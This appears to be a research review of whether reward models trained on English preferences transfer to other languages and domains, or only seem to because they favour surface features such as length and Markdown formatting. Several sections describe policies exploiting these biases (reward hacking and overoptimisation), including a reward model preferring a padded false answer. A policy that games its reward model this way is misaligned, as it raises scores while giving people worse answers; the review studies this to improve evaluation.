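# Surface-feature explanations for reward model transfer across languages and domains

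## What a transfer claim says and how a surface feature could produce it

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to track how much people would prefer that response. Developers train reward models on human comparisons of responses, then use the scores to select a language model's responses or to train it to produce ones people like. That language model is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

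Human comparisons are expensive to gather, especially outside English. A cheaper option is reward model transfer, which means using a reward model, without retraining, in a language or domain absent from its preference data. The language or domain of the preference data is called the source, and the new one is called the target.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between pairs of languages and found that people often preferred the resulting policies. Their explanation is that a good English answer remains good when translated into Spanish, so a model that can judge quality in one language should be able to judge it in another, provided the underlying multilingual language model understands both. *Relic* (2025), a study of Indian languages, also attributes transfer to multilingual knowledge, though it found English-trained reward models unreliable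 for languages with little training text. A simpler explanation is that preferred answers may look alike across languages, for instance by being longer or better formatted, and a reward model that has learned to favor these features will seem to transfer. Length and formatting are surface features, which can be identified without judging a text's content.

### How developers train and use a reward model

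Developers train a reward model on prompts, each with one response that people chose and one that they rejected. In the standard design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they add a small linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y.

To connect these numbers with human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden strength and takes the probability that the first response wins to be its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of the score gives

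P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance for the higher-scoring response. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows as that lead shrinks and reverses. It is 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, 0.69 when the two are tied, and 2.13 when the chosen response is behind by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, and a single score has no absolute meaning. The loss also does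 not depend on why the chosen response scores higher, whether because of a correct fact or an extra paragraph.

Once trained, the reward model can act on a policy in two common ways. In best-of-n, the policy produces n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Wu and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

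r(x, y) − β (log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)),

where π is the policy during training, π₀ is the policy at the start, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. Under either method the score alone decides which answers win. No person checks whether the winning answer is better.

### Two kinds of evidence for transfer

Researchers support transfer claims with two different measurements. The first, pairwise accuracy, is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, so guessing gives 50%. In a transfer test, the pairs are in the target language or domain. For example, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports tests of English-trained reward models on comparisons machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese.

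The other measurement is the win rate of a policy aligned using the transferred reward model. A judge, either a person or a prompted language model (an LLM judge), compares this policy's answers with those of a comparison policy, typically the same policy before alignment. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the aligned policy's answer, and 50% means that alignment brought no improvement.

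Pairwise accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, usually written by other systems, while a win rate is measured on answers that the reward model helped to select and also depends on the judge's preferences, so neither can substitute for the other. When Wu and colleagues ranked source languages for summarisation, once by the reward model's accuracy on human-rated summaries and once by win rate, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning extremely slow if its scores barely separate the answers that the policy is likely to give. They also warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's answers differ a lot from those in the benchmark.

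### How a surface feature enters the score

It helps to write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = content part + surface part.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) treats a reward model's score as an underlying reward plus a bias term that depends on a characteristic such as length. The surface part of the score is the part that changes when someone alters an answer's appearance but not its substance. The reward model ranks a pair correctly when the differences between the two responses in content and surface scores sum to favour the preferred response. If the content difference is small, the surface difference determines the ranking.

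Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers to a question about why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is long, with bold type and several paragraphs, and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a reward model from 2024, scored the false answer at −3.031 and the correct one at −3.047. The margin is tiny, but best-of-n would select the false answer.

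The sum is a simplification because a surface feature can carry information about what people value. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and some readers want bullet points. This is also why training tends to give surface features weight. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which a hidden factor raises both content quality and response length, while human preference depends on content quality alone. The simulated reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measure of content quality. Length has no true effect on preference, but an ordinary regression gives it a weight of about 0.53 because it helps predict the part of content quality that the noisy measure misses.

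A surface feature must meet three conditions to produce apparent transfer, and one that meets all three is a confound. It must predict the preference label in the source, or training would give it no weight. It must also predict the label in the target, in the same direction. Finally, the reward model must be able to detect it in both the source and the target.

Length is an obvious candidate, since a text has a length in any script. Wu and colleagues imagine a reward model that overrates certain words of its own language. A policy writing in another language would rarely produce those words, so this bias fails the third condition and could not explain success across languages. Length would fail the second condition if people favoured long answers in the source and short ones in the target, and relying on it would then lower pairwise accuracy. A feature that meets the conditions could account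 for the transfer, but whether a particular reward model relies on it must be tested separately. Where the evidence is a win rate, the explanation also requires that the judge favour the feature.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reward model trained only on English comparisons scores 1,000 pairs of Turkish answers with known human preferences. In 650 pairs, the surface features favour the answer that people preferred. In the other 350, called conflict pairs, they favour the answer that people rejected. The reward model is right on 90% of the first group (585 pairs) and 33% of the conflict pairs (about 116), so its pairwise accuracy is about 70%.

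| Pairs | Share of pairs | Invented reward model | Reward model blind to surface features | Always choosing the better-looking answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface favours the preferred answer | 65% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Conflict pairs | 35% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 70% | 65% |

The invented reward model's 70% accuracy in a language absent from its training data is not enough to show that its judgment of content transferred. When the answer with better content is not the better-looking one, its accuracy falls below 50%. It prefers the better-looking answer in 82% of all pairs, so it matches surface features more often than it matches people's choices. A reward model that ignored surface features could have the same overall accuracy, and only splitting the results by type of pair would show the difference. The crude rule in the last column reaches 65%, so a fair test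 has to compare the reward model with a predictor that uses only surface features.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much content and surface features each contribute to the score. Suppose every pair has the same content gap and the same surface gap, and read the accuracies as probabilities. Then 90% corresponds to a total gap of 2.2 and 33% to a gap of −0.7. A content gap of about 0.7 and a surface gap of about 1.5 give roughly these totals, the first when the surface gap is added and the second when it is subtracted. Surface features therefore count for about twice as much as content in this reward model.

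Reward models have shown much the same pattern within English. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The leading reward model of the time was right on 89.0% of pairs when the correct answer was more elaborate and 46.6% when the incorrect one was. Its average was 70.1% with pairs of equal style included. The strongest model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reached 97.6% and 93.5% on the same comparisons, but six of the eight models in that series scored between 55% and 70% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

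How large the problem appears also depends on which pairs are tested. Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX was right on 78% of pairs in RewardBench, an older benchmark, when the preferred answer was the shorter one. It was right on 50% of the pairs in *RM-Bench* where style favours the wrong answer. Many errors in *RM-Bench* are subtle by design, so the two answers differ little in content and a surface difference can more easily outweigh that.

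The closest match to the invented 33% comes from *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,000 English pairs in which people had rejected a response at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. Five reward models averaged 32.8% accuracy on these pairs, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. Faulty labels may explain some of the shortfall, because selecting pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer also selects careless votes, and a sound reward model would be marked wrong on those.

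### Why the two readings predict different behaviour

The same test results can fit a reward model that learned what people value or one that learned what preferred answers look like. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, and that collecting more data of the same kind does not settle which one is right. The difference shows once a policy is optimized to raise the score. More optimization should give better answers if the score tracks what people value, but if it tracks appearance, the policy can raise the score by exaggerating that appearance, which may then no longer correlate with quality as it did in the test pairs.

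*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt, which it gives with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores on a spurious feature are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The learned reward gives acceptability a weight of 0.6 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.4, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The least acceptable answer gets the highest reward, but because it is rare, the reward is still higher for the more acceptable answer in 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from this policy.

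With these figures, best-of-n selection first raises average acceptability and then lowers it. The average is 0.74 without selection and 0.84 at n = 4, where a comparison with the original policy would show an improvement. At n = 64, most samples contain the rare answer and the average falls to 0.54. At n = 256 it is 0.40. With a reward that depended only on acceptability, the average would approach 0.9. The harmful stage is called overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can also occur under reinforcement learning.

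Actual training runs show a milder version. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with the reward model that had scored 20.3% on their conflict pairs. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while an LLM judge's quality rating barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. After they edited the reward model to weaken its dependence on surface and stylistic attributes, the same training produced answers averaging 285 words, with a rating of 4.53. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edit shortened the average answer from 318 to 291 words and left the quality rating at about 4.0.

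## What the main transfer studies measured

Most of the evidence that reward models transfer between languages comes from two studies. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on human judgments in several languages and measured how good the resulting policies were. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on English comparisons and on machine translations of those comparisons, and mainly measured pairwise accuracy. Later studies cover more languages, including some in which reward models do little better than guessing.

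### Human judgments in several languages

Wu and colleagues studied summarisation and dialogue. For summarisation they used Seahorse, a dataset of documents and summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. People had rated each summary separately, so the reward models learned to classify summaries as good or bad instead of ranking pairs. Each language had about 7,700 to 14,000 training examples. The underlying model was mT5-XL, a multilingual model from 2021 with 3.7 billion parameters.

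The dialogue experiments used OpenAssistant, a collection of chats with human preferences between replies, and PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023. They covered only the three languages with the most data: English (22,076 training pairs), Spanish (13,714) and Russian (2,627).

In the main experiments, the researchers first fine-tuned each policy on example answers in the target language. A policy meant to write Turkish summaries had therefore already been trained on Turkish summaries, and only the reward model came from another language. When they replaced the target-language examples with machine-translated ones, best-of-n results were substantially worse.

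They then aligned each policy with each reward model, using best-of-n with 64 samples and, separately, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO worked poorly on OpenAssistant, as the dataset's creators had also found, so the dialogue results rely mainly on best-of-n. Win rates compare each aligned policy with the same policy before alignment.

The study used three kinds of evaluator. A reward model trained on the target language's own preference data scored the answers before and after alignment. Two larger language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, served as judges. Self-described native or advanced speakers compared answers in English and Spanish, making 250 comparisons for each language pair under reinforcement learning and 100 under best-of-n.

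In the best-of-n summarisation experiment, judged by PaLM-2-L, the 30 cross-lingual pairs had an average win rate of 58.8% against the unaligned policy. The six same-language reward models averaged 58.7%, so using a reward model from another language did not lower the win rate on average. Individual pairs varied a lot. The English reward model reached 70.7% on Russian summaries, while the Russian reward model reached only 46.5% on English ones. Four of the 30 pairs fell below 50%.

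Human evaluators gave these win rates for summaries, in percent:

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-n | English, PPO | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| English | 60.9 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

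The 20 cross-lingual figures in this table average about 62%. The paper's abstract gives the maximum, with people preferring the aligned models in more than 70% of cases. That maximum comes from a single dialogue result, in which the Spanish reward model reached 71.4% on English answers. With about 100 comparisons, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points either way. The English reward model reached 52.0% on Spanish dialogue, which is indistinguishable from no improvement at that sample size.

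### When a foreign reward model does better

Surprisingly, a foreign reward model sometimes produced a better policy than one trained in the target language. Under PPO, four of the five foreign reward models had higher human-judged win rates than the same-language one in both English and Spanish. The largest lead was 4.8 points, for the Vietnamese reward model on English summaries. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the human evaluation alone does not establish that any particular foreign reward model was better.

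The LLM judges made many more comparisons, and their results are more consistent. In summarisation with best-of-n, both PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 gave the English reward model a higher win rate than the target language's own reward model in all five non-English languages. In Turkish, for example, with PaLM-2-L as judge, the win rate was 67.2% for the English reward model and 60.4% for the Turkish one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy can more easily exploit the quirks of a reward model trained in its own language. The amount of training data may also matter in some cases. On a test set of only 135 Russian dialogue pairs, the Russian reward model, which had the least training data, was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the English model and 77.0% for the Spanish model. In summarisation, however, the ranking of source languages did not follow the amount of preference data.

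Transfer success did not follow how common each language was in mT5's training text. The researchers also tested whether transfer worked better between languages that share grammatical or phonological features, and found no significant effect for any feature after correcting for the number of tests. Under PPO, the best source language for English summaries was Vietnamese, which is unrelated to English. These patterns fit either explanation of transfer, that reward models learn a sense of quality that applies across languages or that they rely on surface features the languages share.

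Transfer looks worse when measured by pairwise accuracy. On Turkish summaries, the English reward model matched the human rating in 66.5% of cases, compared with 73.2% for the Turkish reward model, even though the English model had produced the better Turkish policy. In dialogue, a rule that used only length was sometimes more accurate than the reward models.

Wu and colleagues also report no sign of overoptimization, because win rates showed no clear relation to how far the policies had moved from their starting points. However, they compared different language pairs rather than following one pair as optimization increased.

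### English comparisons and their translations

Hong and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with newer models. They built a training set of 86,000 English comparisons from five existing datasets and machine-translated it into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They used each version to train reward models from two multilingual models released in 2024, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then translated RewardBench, the English benchmark, into the same four languages and in each language compared the reward models trained on the English originals with those trained on that language's translations.

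This design keeps the content of the training data the same, so differences in the amount or topic of the data cannot explain the results. However, the target-language reward models were trained on machine translations. Even if the English reward model beats them, it might not beat one trained on preferences collected in Spanish or Korean.

Many of the training labels also came from a model rather than people. The researchers drew their training set from 108,000 comparisons. For about 60,000 of these, two language models wrote the answers and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, chose between them. Much of what transferred in this study may therefore be ArmoRM's scoring patterns, including any bias toward surface features.

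The English reward models had the higher average accuracy in all eight comparisons. Their lead ranged from 4.3 to 6.0 percentage points with Llama and from 2.6 to 4.3 with Qwen. They were still much less accurate outside English. The Llama version was right on 90.0% of the original benchmark, 79.3% of the Spanish translation and 70.2% of the Chinese translation.

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues used the reward models to align a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They translated 10,000 prompts into each language, sampled four answers per prompt, and used the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

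The evaluation used a multilingual version of AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared the policy's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The English reward models raised the win rate by 9.5 points on average across the four languages and by 11.8 points at most. Policies aligned with the English reward model scored at most 1.5 points below those aligned with the target-language one. No people judged these answers, so the gains show only that GPT-4o preferred the policies' answers more often.

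### The same results without the reasoning category

RewardBench has four categories. Chat contains ordinary requests, and Chat-Hard contains trickier ones in which the worse answer can look convincing. Safety tests how reward models treat harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Reasoning consists of math and programming problems. Hong and colleagues give the four categories equal weight in their average, and note that the English reward models did especially well on reasoning.

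A study of transfer between languages needs to treat the reasoning category separately. Formulas and program code probably change less in translation than ordinary prose does, so a reward model may be able to judge reasoning answers with less understanding of the target language. A high reasoning score is therefore weaker evidence that the model's judgment of Chinese or Korean prose carried over from English.

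Hong and colleagues do not report averages without reasoning. The following calculation is new and uses the category scores that they published. For Chinese with Llama-3.2-3B, the averages over Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety are:

English reward model: (54.7 + 64.0 + 82.6) / 3 = 67.1

Chinese reward model: (68.7 + 59.9 + 81.2) / 3 = 69.9

The English model's lead of 4.6 points thus becomes a deficit of 2.8. The table gives the same calculation for every language and includes the paper's appendix results for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure is the English reward model's accuracy minus the target-language reward model's, in percentage points.

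| Base model | Target language | All four categories | Reasoning only | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Spanish | +4.3 | +6.9 | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Italian | +6.0 | +9.4 | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | +4.3 | +12.9 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | +4.6 | +26.7 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Spanish | +2.6 | +5.4 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Italian | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Korean | +4.3 | +12.2 | +1.7 |
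| Qwen2.5-3B | Chinese | +2.8 | +16.9 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spanish | −0.9 | −5.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Italian | +0.9 | −3.4 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | +0.6 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chinese | +1.1 | +11.7 | −2.5 |

With the two 3B models, the English reward model's average lead fell from about 4.0 points to about 1.5 when reasoning was excluded. It kept a lead in Spanish, Italian and Korean, but fell behind in Chinese with both models. With the 7B model, it had almost no average lead, with or without reasoning. On the full Chinese benchmark, the 7B reward model trained on Spanish translations did best, scoring 73.2% compared with 70.7% for the English one.

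The calculation shows that much of the English advantage at 3B came from mathematics and code, but it does not show that transfer failed. The smaller differences in the last column could be noise, since the Chat category has only a few hundred pairs. Leaving out reasoning after seeing the results also gives some freedom to choose a conclusion, and correctness matters a great deal in that category.

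The Llama reward model trained on Chinese translations was right on only 52.6% of Chinese reasoning pairs, close to guessing, but on 86.6% of the English originals. It had evidently learned something useful about reasoning answers, so part of the English model's 26.7-point lead may reflect problems with the translated test or with how the reward model handles it.

The English reward models had a similar problem with Chinese chat, where the preference for good answers they showed in English hardly carried over. The Llama version fell from 92.5% on English chat to 54.7% on the Chinese translation, while reward models trained on Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese translations scored between 61.2% and 68.7% on the same Chinese test. Both Qwen models showed the same pattern. The models trained on translations may have done better because their training data was machine-translated, as was the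 test.

### Tests in more languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested existing reward models across a wider range of languages. For *M-RewardBench*, they translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and filtered out bad translations. To check that the original preferences still held, they asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated answers. After corrections, the speakers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 94% to 98% of the sample.

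One study tested 25 models of three types on an English benchmark and a translated version of it. Ordinary reward models scored more than 8 points lower on average on the translated version, and the worst dropped by more than 13. Models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, dropped by about as much. LLM judges dropped by only 3 points on average.

The losses also varied by category. The ten best models lost an average of 2.3 points in reasoning and between 5.6 and 6.2 points in each of the other three categories, which supports treating reasoning separately. URM-Llama-3.1-8B, the best ordinary reward model in the test, lost 20.8 points in chat. Gureja and colleagues also found that none of the models consistently chose the same answer to an item in English and in translation, so a reward model can have similar accuracy in two languages but be right about different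 pairs.

Newer reward models have improved on these results. *mR3* (2025) still describes existing reward models as weaker outside English, but *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperforms the models that Gureja and colleagues tested.

Related work transfers preferences without a separate reward model. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) starts from a policy already aligned in English and uses its implicit reward, which reflects how alignment changed the probability of an answer. The method uses this reward to score answers written in other languages to English instructions, trains the policy on the resulting pairs, and repeats the process. The paper reports improvements in English and the other languages, including some with less training text.

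Transfer fails most clearly in *Relic*, which took two open reward models that did well on Hindi and tested them on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. The test data came from three English preference datasets, machine-translated into each language and reviewed by hand, with 700 test pairs per dataset and language. Without further help, the reward models averaged about 53% accuracy across all 24 combinations of model, dataset and language, with individual results ranging from 43.8% to 62.5%.

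Adding labelled examples from related, better-resourced languages to the reward model's input improved its accuracy. On one safety dataset, the larger reward model's average accuracy over the four languages rose from 52% to 68%. The reward model itself was unchanged, so it could make some use of answers in these languages when given examples for comparison.

The failures are some evidence against the simplest surface explanation, that reward models favor answers by length. A long answer usually remains longer than a short one after translation into Bodo, so a reward model that depended on length alone should have kept much of its accuracy. The near-random results suggest that successful transfer requires some competence in the target language. But length may have predicted the preferred answer poorly in these datasets even in English, and *Relic* has no length baseline to check this.

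Scores may not be comparable across languages, even where pairwise accuracy does not fall. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four LLM judges the same content in 23 languages, using the translations from Gureja and colleagues. Languages with less training text tended to receive higher scores, and the reward models gave English the lowest average score.

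Pairwise accuracy cannot detect a constant shift in scores between languages, because it depends only on score differences within a language. The shift matters when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. Zhou and colleagues used one threshold for all languages in a safety test and found that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones, although its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. A constant shift would not affect best-of-n within a single language, but a developer who compares answers across languages could end up rewarding the choice of language.

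Zhou and colleagues' detailed results include large exceptions to the uniformly high pairwise accuracy they describe. URM-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 97% of English chat pairs but only 56% of Hebrew ones, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 99% and 74%, respectively. Averages over many languages can therefore hide languages in which transfer barely works.

### Which surface features the studies controlled for

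A translated benchmark keeps content roughly constant across languages, but it also preserves many surface differences between the two answers in a pair. If the preferred English answer is longer and has more bullet points, the same will probably be true of its translation. Separating the effects of content and appearance therefore requires another control.

Few of these studies test for the influence of surface features. Wu and colleagues compared their reward models' accuracy with that of a length rule, but they did not test whether length explained the win rates. Hong and colleagues trained partly on OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce evaluators' biases, but their paper reports no test of how much the reward models still relied on surface features. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) measured the influence of surface features on judgments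 about culture and found that training a model to reason about cultural criteria before judging reduced it. Its experiments concern how to improve these judgments and do not repeat the two main studies' transfer comparisons.

| Study | Length and formatting | English fragments and language identity | Translation effects | Judge of the aligned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Length rule for accuracy only; no formatting control | No control | Preference data in each language; also compared with training on translated data | People, two LLM judges and target-language reward models |
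| Hong and colleagues | No control | No control | No control; target-language training and test data are machine translations | One LLM judge |
| Gureja and colleagues | None in the main text | None in the main text | Compared two translation systems; native speakers checked labels in three languages | No policy aligned |
| *Relic* | No control | No control | Manual review of machine translations | No policy aligned |
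| Zhou and colleagues | None in the main text | Compared scores for the same content across languages; tested some mixed-language prompts | Used the translations from Gureja and colleagues | No policy aligned |

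## Checking for length and formatting

Differences in length and formatting usually remain after translation, and recognising them takes almost no knowledge of the language. For example, Markdown, the plain-text notation that most chat models use for formatting, marks bold type with asterisks and headings with number signs in every language.

A reward model can therefore detect length and formatting even in a language it has barely learned. If people in both the source and the target tend to choose longer and better-formatted answers, these features meet all three conditions for a confound. That makes them the most likely cause of false transfer and the first thing to check.

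### A rule that uses only length

Wu and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule that ignores everything except length. For dialogue, where the data consists of pairs, the rule works as follows:

1. On the training pairs, measure the accuracy of always choosing the longer reply and of always choosing the shorter one.
2. Keep whichever direction is more accurate.
3. Apply that choice to the validation pairs and compare its accuracy with the reward model's.

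For summarisation, people rated each summary separately, so the rule also needs a threshold. The training data again determines both the threshold and whether the rule labels all summaries above it or all summaries below it as good.

Fitting the rule on training data keeps the comparison fair, since a rule tuned on the validation labels would look better than it is. In a transfer test, the training data should come from the source language, because the reward model was also trained without target-language labels.

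The reward models often beat the length rule on summaries, but in dialogue they sometimes scored below it. Two predictors can have similar accuracy and be right about different pairs, so these scores do not prove that the reward models relied on length. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how often the reward models and the rule made the same choice.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

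The reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of validation examples. Wu and colleagues calculated that unrelated predictors with the same accuracies would agree on 56.6%.

The expected figure comes from a short calculation. Suppose the reward model is right with probability a, the length rule is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. With only two possible choices, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

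expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If both are right 68.2% of the time, this gives 0.465 + 0.101 = 0.566. The published figure is an average over models, so 68.2% is only an illustrative accuracy that reproduces it.

Agreement exceeded chance by 16.0 percentage points, out of a possible 100 − 56.6 = 43.4. That is 16.0 / 43.4, or about 37% of the possible range. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, has the same form.

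Wu and colleagues reply that 72.6% is far from full agreement, so the reward models did not rely only on length. That is correct, but length could still have had a large influence. A rough estimate, which is not in their paper, assumes that the reward model and the length rule are each right on 68.2% of pairs and disagree on 27.4%. Each must then be right on half of the disagreements. The reward model is therefore right on 80% of the pairs where the length rule is right, but only 43% of the pairs where the rule is wrong.

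The 43% estimate depends on the assumed accuracies. It would rise to 52% if the reward model were ten points more accurate than the rule, and fall to 33% if it were ten points less accurate. Publishing accuracy separately for the two groups of pairs would remove the need to guess.

The same assumptions also allow a milder reading. The reward model chose the answer that the length rule favoured in 72.6% of pairs, and people did so in 68.2%, so the model agreed with the rule only slightly more often. Some of the excess agreement may also come from pairs where one answer is both much better and much longer, because a reward model that judges content will agree with the length rule there. The 37% is a reason to look further, but it does not measure how much of the score comes from length.

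Length is also only one surface feature. Wu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted the reward models' scores from the words in each summary, ignoring their order. It accounted for 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another. A richer baseline might therefore match the reward models much more closely than length does. These figures do not show that the models were superficial, though, because words carry content as well as style and a regression with so many inputs can fit partly by chance.

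### Length bias in older and newer reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provide the classic evidence on length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained policies based on Llama-7B using three kinds of English preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). Reinforcement learning lengthened the answers in all three settings. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

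To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared answers within the same band. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit before training.

They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

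where L is a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

The judges' preference for long answers cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer text than training on the length formula did, but its win rate was only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy prevented repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

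A formula that scores responses by length works in any language and needs no preference data. A win rate above 50% in a new language is therefore weak evidence that the reward model's judgment transferred, unless the model also beats such a formula. Wu and colleagues do not make that comparison for their win rates.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports, citing Singhal and colleagues, that the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. The reward models trained on this data amplified the modest imbalance, and the correlation between length and score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72.

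Developers have since tried to remove this bias, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often in both versions.

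All five models showed a length bias, but its direction varied. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A test for length bias must therefore allow for either direction. A preference for short answers can also produce false transfer if people in the source and target share it.

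### The same answers in different styles

A reward model that prefers long answers may do so because those answers are better. *RM-Bench* therefore varies the style of correct and incorrect answers independently. Most of the original answers came from GPT-4o, in its usual detailed style with Markdown. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to remove the formatting without changing the content, and then to summarise the plain version. Each answer exists in concise, detailed and detailed-with-Markdown form.

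Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in the three Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the three Hard ones. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy indicates how much style affects a reward model's choices.

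In the benchmark's chat category, correct answers average 40 tokens when concise and 351 when detailed, so the concise versions must leave out useful material as well as padding. Incorrect detailed answers there average 406 tokens, so even the Normal pairs do not match exactly in length. The benchmark is also in English. To use it to study transfer across languages, researchers would have to translate all six versions of each pair and check that the errors survived.

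Wang and colleagues used the three groups to reduce a reward model's reliance on style, with a method they call patterning. They trained a model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to calculate new weights intended to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model.

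Shinoda and colleagues tested two simpler corrections on FsfairX. A length penalty subtracted 0.001 points from the score for each character. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used regression to estimate the part of the score that varies with length, then subtracted it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
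| Gemma 2 9B | Patterning | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
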